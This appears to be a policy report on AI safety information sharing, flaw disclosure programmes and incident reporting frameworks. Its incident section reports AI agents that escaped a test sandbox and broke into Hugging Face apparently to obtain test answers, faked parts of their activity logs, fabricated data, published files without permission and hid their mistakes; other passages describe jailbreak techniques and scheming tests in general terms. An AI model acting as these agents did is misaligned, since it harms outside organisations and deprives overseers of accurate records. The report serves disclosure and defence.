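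The Frontier Model Forum says it has built legal and technical systems that keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It doesn't appear to have published the agreement governing these exchanges, so outsiders can't check what those protections are. But the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all strictly for safety and security. They include improving safeguards, designing red-team exercises, detecting misuse and generating training data to close known safety gaps.

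Suppose Google learned through the Forum that a rival's model could do a dangerous laboratory task. Under these rules, it could write a test for the same ability in Gemini, but it couldn't use the details to improve Gemini as a product. The Forum doesn't explain how anyone would enforce this restriction. Members can't easily see why a competitor changed its training data, so for now the rule seems to depend mostly on trust.

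### Sharing, reporting and response

In the same brief, the Forum adds incident response to its distinction between information sharing and incident reporting:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | All the time | After an incident, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among all the participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
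| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |
| Who | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and other oversight bodies | The developer's own teams and those affected |

If a developer discovered that criminals were using a jailbreak to write ransomware, it might carry out incident response, incident reporting and information sharing on the same day. Its security staff would close the accounts and tighten the filter. Its lawyers would notify the authority required by law. Its researchers could also describe the jailbreak to the other Forum members so that those members could test their own models.

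The Forum's main argument for keeping these activities apart is that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report. It also warns that very broad reporting rules could overwhelm regulators with minor cases, and that a duty to report doesn't provide the staff to respond. These arguments are plausible, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so they also benefit from keeping that duty narrow. The public can't see anything they handle through voluntary sharing instead.

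### What members have exchanged so far

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared information in all three categories. Its examples were security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for "dual-use prompts", requests in biology or cybersecurity that could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. By May, the Forum was crediting the exchange with concrete improvements to safety and security across its member firms.

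It didn't describe any of those improvements. Neither document states how many items were shared, which firms contributed them, how quickly recipients acted or how many flaws they fixed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the channel handles urgent warnings every week or occasional collections of old prompts.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since describing an unrepaired jailbreak would help attackers. A simple count of what members share could also mislead, because a member could send hundreds of trivial prompts. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US House subcommittee that such channels should focus on meaningful information instead of volume. But the Forum could publish the typical time from warning to repair without revealing any attack. If members adopted its proposed severity scale, it could also report how many serious jailbreaks they had exchanged.

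In the most specific use of the Forum made public so far, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been helping one another detect adversarial distillation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Adversarial distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one in breach of its terms of service. Meserole argues that it is a security problem because the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. It is also a commercial problem for the companies being copied, and they may find it easier to cooperate against a shared competitor than to tell one another about their own weaknesses.

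### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that these wouldn't interfere with the tests.

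OpenAI's tests covered four areas:

- Conflicting instructions: the Claude models were generally good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's. In one test, both kept a secret password every time, as did o3.
- Jailbreaks: OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways. Claude scored somewhat below o3 and o4-mini. Its main weakness was questions in the past tense, which ask how people used to do something harmful.
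- Invented facts: Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers.
- Scheming, or deceptive behaviour in pursuit of a goal: o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall.

Anthropic's tests covered flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation and help with misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs or biological weapons. Neither company's models appeared to be seriously misaligned.

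The jailbreak scores show why it helps to publish the analysis behind a result as well as the result. After reading many of the transcripts, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models came from errors by the automated grader, which often marked polite, partial refusals as failures. Without that review, readers could have been left with the wrong ranking.

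Another test depended on attacks transferring between models. OpenAI replayed to Claude, word for word, conversations in which human red teamers had led OpenAI's models to break their instructions. Claude did very well, but a replay can only reveal weaknesses that the two companies' models share, and Claude may have had others that nobody looked for. OpenAI warned against treating the results as an exact comparison.

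It is less clear how much either company learned about its own models. OpenAI found Anthropic's more unusual scenarios valuable, but said that the problems Anthropic identified largely matched OpenAI's existing research priorities. OpenAI didn't name a flaw that it first heard about from Anthropic. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had also released GPT-5 and was already replacing the models Anthropic had tested. The exercise was useful as an outside check on each company's claims, but it came rather late to serve as an early warning.

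Neither company appears to have published a second round by early December 2026. Techzine reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon after the tests because of a dispute over terms of use. OpenAI wrote that the tests were fairly easy to run and that more standardised tools would make future rounds easier, so the obstacles are probably more commercial than technical.

### Developers outside the Forum

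The Forum has six members, and many capable models come from developers outside it. xAI, Cohere and Mistral all had models in the 2025 competition, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot had models in the next one. Some of these firms would probably benefit more from warnings than the members do, since transferred attacks succeed most often against weaker models. But members' models can be vulnerable too. Amazon is a member, and its Nova 1 Premier fell to 51% of the transferred attacks, nearly as many as Qwen did.

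A warning is less useful to a developer of open-weight models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't repair their copies, and anyone who wants to misuse it can remove the safeguards. The developer can still improve the next version, and companies that host the model can add filters. Releasing a model's weights doesn't bar a developer from the Forum, since Meta is a member and has released the weights of its Llama models.

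The obstacle for Chinese developers is political. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory published in September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models on a large scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China dismissed the claims, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). To the Forum's members, these six companies look more like a threat to warn one another about than like partners. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what firms may share under export control and antitrust law, so even a member that wanted to warn a Chinese rival might hesitate.

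A criminal can choose whichever capable model is easiest to jailbreak, so a warning that reaches only six companies protects their models better than it protects the public. But people could misuse a working jailbreak if it leaked, and every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. How widely developers should share warnings depends largely on whether they can usefully warn outsiders without giving them a working attack. In many cases, it might be enough to describe the trick or share a test that shows whether a model is vulnerable to it.

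In February 2026 the Forum said it would try out voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and create further channels with governments and others where needed. In May it was still working on this, and it doesn't appear to have announced any outside participant since. It also hasn't published criteria for admission. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all Forum members, may soon have another venue as well, since they are planning their own standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

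A company that only builds on another company's model doesn't directly receive the warnings that developers share with one another. If a red team at one developer found a trick that also worked on a bank's chatbot, which was built on a different developer's model, the bank would benefit only after its own developer had received the warning and repaired the model. Until then, the bank wouldn't know that it needed to check its filter.

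## How can outside researchers report a flaw that affects many AI systems?

Members of the Frontier Model Forum can warn one another privately, but an independent researcher has to approach each company separately. Suppose the bank's red teamer tries her fraud-awareness story on other chatbots in her spare time, and it works on a dozen of them. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Before she starts, she also has to work out which companies accept reports of jailbreaks, whether they will make her promise secrecy, and whether her tests broke their terms of use.

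### What happens to jailbreak reports

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, reported a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI). A universal jailbreak is a technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. SpaceXAI pays outsiders for finding flaws through its bug bounty programme, but it excludes model problems and asks people to email those instead. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

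In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI all exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Google relies on feedback buttons inside its products, which let a user flag one bad answer but not describe the method behind it. Google's reason is that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples.

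They also suggest that companies may fear lawsuits. A written record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence, so a company has some reason not to answer a report. This is plausible, but there is no evidence that it explains SpaceXAI's silence.

OpenAI and Anthropic do pay for some jailbreaks, usually on condition that the researcher signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Their published terms, with Gleave's account of the other companies, give this picture:

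| Programme | What it accepts | Top reward | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code, not jailbreaks | Varies | Researcher agrees the timing of publication |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | Application and NDA |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreak programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | Open to anyone, no NDA, agreed timing |
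| OpenAI, safety bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks and some other abuse, not jailbreaks | Not in the announcement | Application |
| OpenAI, bio bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $50,000 | Application and NDA |
| Google, Meta, SpaceXAI | Conventional security flaws, not jailbreaks | None for jailbreaks | Feedback buttons or email at Google and SpaceXAI |

The terms support most of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaints, but not all. They write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak involving weapons of mass destruction. In January 2026, however, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had an open form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats, and its bounty terms of May 2026 also invited jailbreak reports by email. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also wanted year-round programmes, and OpenAI (2026) had made its biological bounty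 permanent and doubled the reward in July.

They present both bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the current terms are about biology, so Barton-Cooper's chemical weapon jailbreak would probably not have earned a reward from either company.

The bounties also cover a narrow kind of attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required the winner to find a single prompt that made the model answer five biology questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. A trick that builds up over several turns, like the bank tester's, wouldn't have won, though OpenAI might have paid something for a partial success.

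Still, these programmes are new. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported in August 2024 that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot answers. Anthropic then ran a public challenge in which 339 people had more than 300,000 exchanges with its model. Four teams won a total of $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. That is less than 20 cents per exchange, because only the winners were paid. Conventional security flaws can still earn researchers far more. OpenAI's bug bounty now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

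### The 2025 proposal and its roots in software security

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a common system for reporting AI flaws. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises its four parts: a standard report, disclosure programmes run by developers, a safe harbour for good-faith researchers, and a centre to coordinate everyone involved. Each part has a counterpart in software security, where researchers and companies have practised coordinated disclosure for decades. Under this practice, a researcher tells the affected companies about a flaw and agrees with them when and how to publish it. Each counterpart needs some changes before it works for AI.

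The standard report would identify the system, the time, the policy that the flaw violates and the steps to reproduce it, much as a software bug report does. Most software bugs appear every time someone follows the steps, but a model's answers vary, so Longpre and Appel also want statistics on how often the problem occurs. A developer can also change the model behind its website without users noticing, which may leave the researcher unable to reproduce the flaw.

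The second part, a disclosure programme, would give researchers a proper interface, the option to remain anonymous and a written policy, instead of just an email address. Longpre and Appel also want bounties to cover safety and trustworthiness, because most companies pay only for security flaws. Deciding what counts as a flaw is difficult. People agree that a leaked password database is a failure, but disagree about whether a model should have answered a borderline medical question. To address this, the organisers of a red-teaming event at DEF CON told participants what the model was for, required statistical evidence, and had an independent panel settle disputes.

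To deal with variation in results, OpenAI's safety bounty accepts a hijack of a user's agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). This saves staff from investigating flukes but excludes some serious attacks. A hidden instruction that hijacked 35% of the agents that read it would not qualify, even if a criminal could put it in front of thousands of them.

The third part, safe harbour, is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow set rules. Longpre and Appel argue that researchers need one because terms of use often forbid things like "reverse engineering", which a company could interpret broadly enough to cover testing. Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* not to pursue researchers who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to comply. But the policy excludes adversarial testing of models, so someone who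 tests jailbreaks can't be sure the promise applies. OpenAI didn't mention legal protection when it announced its safety and biology bounties, though the full terms may include some.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a template for companies to adopt, closes most of this gap. A company that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorised, waives any terms of use that would restrict that research, and promises not to sue or report the researcher. It can make this promise only for its own systems. If the bank adopted the statement, an outsider could test the bank's filter without fearing a lawsuit from the bank, but the developer could still object to attacks on the underlying model.

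The last part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports, pass them to everyone affected and set a date for publication. It would be based on the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this for software since 1988. The software process usually ends with a patch, but many flaws in AI models can't be patched in the same way. A developer can add a filter or retrain the model, but a reworded attack may still work, so the centre would have trouble deciding when a flaw was fixed. It would also struggle to find everyone affected, because companies rarely announce which model their products use and the centre might not know that the bank's chatbot existed.

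Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose a similar clearinghouse that would also grade each flaw's severity, pay rewards from a fund supported by developers, and publish how long repairs took. According to Stanford HAI, Longpre's team was discussing a pilot of its centre with partners, but neither body appears to exist yet.

### FLARE-AI and the survey behind it

The standard report has got furthest. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, describe an open-source website where anyone can write one and send it to several organisations at once. To design it, they compared 12 existing reporting systems: four run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, three by security bodies, and five by databases and other groups that collect AI flaws or incidents. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found five problems:

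- Reporting channels are hard to find. Many AI researchers didn't know about the ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, and only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.
- Scope and vocabulary differ. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its reward programme.
- The forms collect inconsistent information. One has seven fields and another has 53. Most ask only for the model's name, although developers also need to know the version, the user's location, and whether the person used a website, an API (a direct connection for software) or another company's product.
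- Reports rarely travel. Eight systems have some way of coordinating with other organisations, but there is little sign that developers pass reports to competitors.
- Few systems explain what to do with evidence that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children. A company's safe harbour can't make possession legal.

Longpre and colleagues looked at most of these forms in the second half of 2025, so their survey predates OpenAI's safety bounty and Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks. The rules of those two programmes also differ from each other, so the overall finding probably still holds.

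FLARE-AI accepts reports of any kind of flaw, whether or not it has caused harm. The form has eight steps and starts with three yes-or-no questions: has anyone already been harmed, could someone exploit the flaw, and does it involve child sexual abuse material? If it involves such material, the site doesn't take the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. The answers to the other two questions determine which later questions appear.

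Experts who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted a long one. Longpre and colleagues settled on six required fields and up to 30 in total. The required fields cover the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the impact and the time, though contact details are optional.

When the reporter finishes, the site produces a file that other organisations' software can read and suggests recipients based on the answers. If the report names a model, the site adds that model's developer. It also adds CERT/CC for a security vulnerability and incident databases for an event that harmed someone. The reporter can change this list, or download the file without sending it to anyone. The site then converts the report into the format each recipient uses and sends it by email or through a direct connection. By default the site stores nothing, which matters because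 a central store of unfixed jailbreaks would attract thieves.

### A completed form

Suppose the bank's red teamer notices that three AI assistants misread British dates. This invented flaw is safe to publish. A simplified version of her report might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Has it already caused harm? | No |
| Could someone exploit it on purpose? | No |
| Does it involve child sexual abuse material? | No |
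| Reporter | Name and email address |
| Systems | Assistants A, B and C, with version numbers; public websites, used from the UK |
| Time | 12 November 2026, 10:00 to 12:30 |
| Type of flaw | Misinformation |
| Description | A British letter asks for payment by 05/03/2027. The assistant tells the user to pay by 3 May; the right date is 5 March. |
| Impact | Economic: a possible late fee. Low for one person, higher across all users |
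| People affected | Users in countries that write the day first |
| Steps to reproduce | Open a new chat, paste the sample letter, ask when the payment is due, repeat 50 times |
| Frequency | A: 31 of 50. B: 12 of 50. C: 4 of 50 |
| Publication | Not yet public; planned within 30 days |
| Recipients | The three developers and a database of AI flaws |

She answered no to the first two questions, so this is a hazard report, and the form skips the questions about an attacker's aims and resources. If she reported her fraud-awareness jailbreak, she would answer yes to the second question, and it would be a vulnerability report.

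Whether anyone believes her may depend on the frequency line. Assistant C makes the mistake 8% of the time, so a developer who tried the letter ten times would have about a 43% chance of never seeing the mistake. Without the count of 50, the developer could reasonably close the report as impossible to reproduce.

The question about harm can be hard to answer. The sample report from Longpre and colleagues describes a test that extracted part of an OpenAI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and marks this as having already caused real-world harm. That is defensible if the loss of a trade secret counts as harm, but another reporter could easily have answered no, and the same finding would then have been handled differently.

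### Use since launch

FLARE-AI went online as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues said at the time that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from the site. For the others, they said, it would produce a list of suggested recipients and a file to download. At this stage the site would save the bank's red teamer some writing, but she would probably still have to send most of her reports herself.

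The connection to CERT/CC looks the most developed. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports can go into VINCE, the platform CERT/CC already uses to handle software flaws. CERT/CC experts review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a CVE number and publish a notice to inform both the model's developer and the companies that build on the model, and this notice could eventually reach the bank.

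No figures seem to be available on how many people have filed reports since the launch, or whether any report led to a fix. The paper's evidence comes from before the launch, when security researchers used prototypes to write up flaws they had already found. Their feedback improved the form, but it can't show whether the site makes people report more or developers respond faster.

If many people use the site, recipients may get more reports than they can read. Google froze part of its bug bounty for open-source software in October because of a flood of AI-generated reports (Arntz, 2026, *Google pauses open source bug bounty program after rise in AI submissions*). A shared form could add to this problem by sending one bad report to ten organisations. Researchers consulted by Longpre and colleagues expected many near-copies of the same jailbreak and suggested using software to recognise similar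 reports.

### How much to publish

Software researchers normally keep a flaw secret for a limited time, then publish it whether or not the company has repaired it. Anthropic follows a version of this rule when it finds flaws in other people's software, aiming to share the details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out. Under the much stricter terms of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants may not disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without the company's consent, even after a repair.

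Some of that difference is justified because users can respond to a public software flaw by installing the patch or switching off the affected feature. People whom a biological weapon might harm can't protect themselves with the text of a jailbreak. Only developers and companies that run the model can use it defensively, so publishing the full prompt mainly helps attackers. A reworded version might also keep working long after the official fix.

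But this reasoning justifies keeping only the prompt secret, not the jailbreak's existence, its severity or how long the repair took. Nor does it justify withholding the details from other developers, since jailbreaks often work on their models too. Anthropic tells researchers who find ordinary security flaws that they are free to report similar ones elsewhere, but Gleave and Barton-Cooper note that it is unclear whether the jailbreak NDAs allow the same. They propose letting companies keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but allowing a general description after a repair or a set period, with exceptions for governments and other affected developers. This seems better balanced than the present terms, and Anthropic's cyber programme already comes close to it.

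How much secrecy helps also depends on how hard the jailbreak was to find. Gleave's team combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in some leading models. Hiding any one of those would have added little safety, because an attacker could soon find another. A single working prompt is worth protecting much more carefully when the model has resisted months of expert attacks.

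Most flaws need less caution than this. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calls for giving developers advance warning of security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks and other severe weaknesses in safeguards. It puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category, because they rarely help an attacker much or have a specific technical fix to wait for. The misread dates clearly belong in that second category. The fraud-awareness trick is closer to a security vulnerability, and it would be better for the bank's red teamer to warn the developers first, since that would delay her only briefly.

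A developer may never answer a report, as happened to Barton-Cooper. If the report is about a chemical weapon jailbreak, the researcher can't responsibly publish the method to force a repair. They could still announce when they reported it, what type of harm it involves and that the developer hasn't replied, and give the details privately to a government body that tests models. That would put some pressure on the developer without making the jailbreak public. The researcher couldn't do this if they had signed an NDA that forbids it.

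## How would companies share AI incidents and near misses?

Most reports from outside researchers concern flaws that haven't hurt anyone yet. But in the summer of 2026, several developers learned that models they were testing had attacked real organisations. The developers, a victim and a government institute disclosed these events one at a time and in their own ways, because they had no common procedure to follow. In August, a group of technology companies drafted a shared procedure.

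### The testing incidents of summer 2026

The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Its agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test answers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's court filing. Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets.

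Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out, but in both, Hugging Face knew about the attack first. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, writes that Hugging Face told OpenAI several weeks later. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, relies on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. He writes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation to have some credentials revoked, and learned that they already had been.

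OpenAI disclosed more in a technical report on 26 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and its agents had also reached other outside organisations. In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, in which agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission or hidden their mistakes.

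Other developers had similar problems. On 31 July, Anthropic said that three of its models had attacked targets during tests that were connected to the internet because of a configuration error. One attack reached a real cybersecurity company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The following week, the UK AI Security Institute reported that models from both companies had acted against real people and organisations. Meta later disclosed incidents too.

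OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that their review covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem. Other developers would probably have learned a lot from a review of those topics.

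### What companies would report to SAFE

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that shares open tools for securing AI systems, launched on 27 July with about two dozen members and had more than 120 a week later. On 4 August, some of them published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential channel for incidents and near misses. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat. Hugging Face was drawing partly on its own experience of an incident, and CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI on that incident, according to OpenAI (2026).

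As Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes the draft, members would report when an AI system:

- gets into or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission

Companies would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and a company that believed its test was only a simulation would still have to report what happened. Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would both count.

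The forbidden fraud text that the bank's chatbot wrote probably wouldn't be reportable, because the chatbot didn't get into anyone's system or reveal a secret. If the bank also had an agent that handled invoices, and this agent opened a supplier's private records, that incident would be reportable.

Members would preserve the prompts, the agent's step-by-step traces, the tools it used, and its identities, permissions and credentials. They couldn't recreate these records by rerunning the task, and would need to store them where the agent can't edit them. Mission Local reports that, in the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

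Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) that near misses may be the most useful reports. Breaches make headlines, but nobody publishes the case of an agent that probed a boundary and failed to cross it, even though other companies running similar agents need to know about that behaviour. Deciding which cases matter is difficult, because an agent might run into hundreds of blocked pages in an ordinary working day, and reporting all of them would make it hard to find the one attempt to get around the block.

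### One incident, from discovery to repair

Suppose the bank discovers on Monday 1 March 2027 that its invoice agent logged into a supplier's system during a weekend test and read some customers' payment details. The table combines the deadlines that Axios and the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive report from the draft, on the assumption that every deadline runs from the moment of discovery.

| Deadline | Date | What the bank does |
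|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Monday 1 March | Tells the supplier |
| 72 hours | Thursday 4 March | Warns customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Friday 5 March | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Wednesday 31 March | Publishes a preliminary factual report, if appropriate |
| 90 days | Sunday 30 May | Gives an update on its repairs |

The bank's lawyers would recognise the first two fixed periods from existing law. European data protection law gives companies 72 hours to tell a regulator about many data breaches, and listed companies in the United States have four business days to disclose a cyber incident once they decide it is material. The bank could therefore fit SAFE into procedures it already has.

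The 30-day report is the loosest commitment because it is subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints", and a cautious company could cite at least one of these in almost any serious incident.

A bigger weakness is that a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. If OpenAI had been a member and its 30 days had started on 21 July, its preliminary report would have been due on 20 August. Its technical report came six days later, though its July announcement might have met the requirement. A report on the earlier warning signs would have been far more useful, since it could have reached other organisations before the attack. But OpenAI missed some of those signs, and a reporting deadline would not have helped it notice them.

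### How reports would become shared tests

SAFE would compare reports from different members to find failures they have in common. According to the Linux Foundation, SAFE could then publish reusable tests, detection rules, reference configurations, incident response guidance, and policies that software can read and apply.

Suppose three members report that their agents used passwords left over from earlier jobs. SAFE could recommend that passwords expire when a job ends. It could also publish a test in which a red team leaves a fake password where the agent will find it, along with a rule that raises an alarm if the agent tries to use it. The bank could run this test on its invoice agent without knowing which companies had the incidents.

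Sharing incidents and near misses would give red teams test cases based on real failures at other companies, which they mostly lack. Members have already contributed tools that might run such tests, including PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for automated red teaming.

The reviews behind these recommendations would cover the whole system: the model, its safeguards, its tools, the monitoring, the people operating it and the suppliers. They would be broader than the review OpenAI allowed in August. Companies would also have to show outsiders some of the decisions that reflect worst on them, so members may resist a review of their own incident.

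### Who would run SAFE, and has it started?

The draft calls for independent governance by representatives from across the AI industry and its users, so that no single vendor controls the findings. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". Companies that sell or host AI products wrote much of the draft, so the neutrality of the governing group will depend on who is chosen to serve on it.

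Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, the alliance is open to companies that only use AI. Capital One, BlackRock and Visa are members, so the bank could presumably join and hear about incidents directly.

The largest gap in the alliance's membership is among model developers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had not joined by 4 August, and none appears to have joined since. Two of the three were behind the incidents that prompted the draft. Their customers could still report what an agent did on their own systems, but only the developer can explain what happened during its internal tests. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the alliance and the Forum, but confidentiality rules could limit what they share between the two.

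SAFE doesn't appear to have begun operating, so nobody has to meet its deadlines yet. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as the current request for comments, and the alliance doesn't seem to have announced a launch since.

### Why pilots report their mistakes

SAFE cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model. The system's history goes back to 1974, when a United Airlines crew descended too early on the way into Washington and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's system opened in 1976 and has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others.

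Pilots have good reasons to report safety problems to NASA. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) usually won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence. NASA can't punish anyone and removes names before it shares a report, and the FAA can't use the report to punish the person who wrote it. Pilots also want flights to be safe because they are on the plane.

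AI companies have weaker reasons to report incidents than pilots do. Axios notes that SAFE has no formal safe harbour for members who disclose something damaging. Removing names would also protect companies less, because there are so few frontier developers. Anyone who read an anonymous report about hundreds of agents attacking a model-sharing platform could guess which company it came from. The harm from an incident also falls mostly on others, such as Hugging Face and its customers. While a pilot can file a report alone, an engineer at an AI company would probably need approval from managers and lawyers.

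One incentive to report does carry over from aviation, which is that the event may come to light anyway. A pilot who strays off course knows that a controller may have seen it on radar, and an AI developer knows that the victim of an incident may go public first, as Hugging Face did. But this incentive applies only to events that someone outside the company can see, so it does little to encourage the near-miss reports that SAFE most needs.

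Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. That is encouraging, but Nvidia helped write the draft, and no member has yet had to file an embarrassing report.

The comparison also mixes two parts of aviation safety, incident reporting and accident investigation. Another Nvidia executive, Justin Boitano, likened the software around an agent, which records everything it does, to a flight recorder. Flight recorders matter mainly in accident investigations. A separate agency with legal powers carries out these investigations and publishes its findings, usually with a preliminary report after about 30 days. NASA's system relies on what people write and doesn't accept reports of accidents or crimes, which the FAA's leniency doesn't cover either.

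SAFE would handle both incidents and near misses, so a company might hesitate to report a near miss if it feared that SAFE would later press it to publish. Aviation's arrangement, with a protected channel for near misses and compulsory investigation of accidents, seems better suited to getting candid reports. Under it, the Hugging Face attack would count as an accident, because a real organisation was breached.

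GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, proposes independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, and trials of safe harbours to encourage early reporting. It also recommends checking that developers make the repairs they promise.

### What the law already requires

California's *SB 53*, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties from companies that don't comply.

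The definition of a critical incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category excludes deception during an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour.

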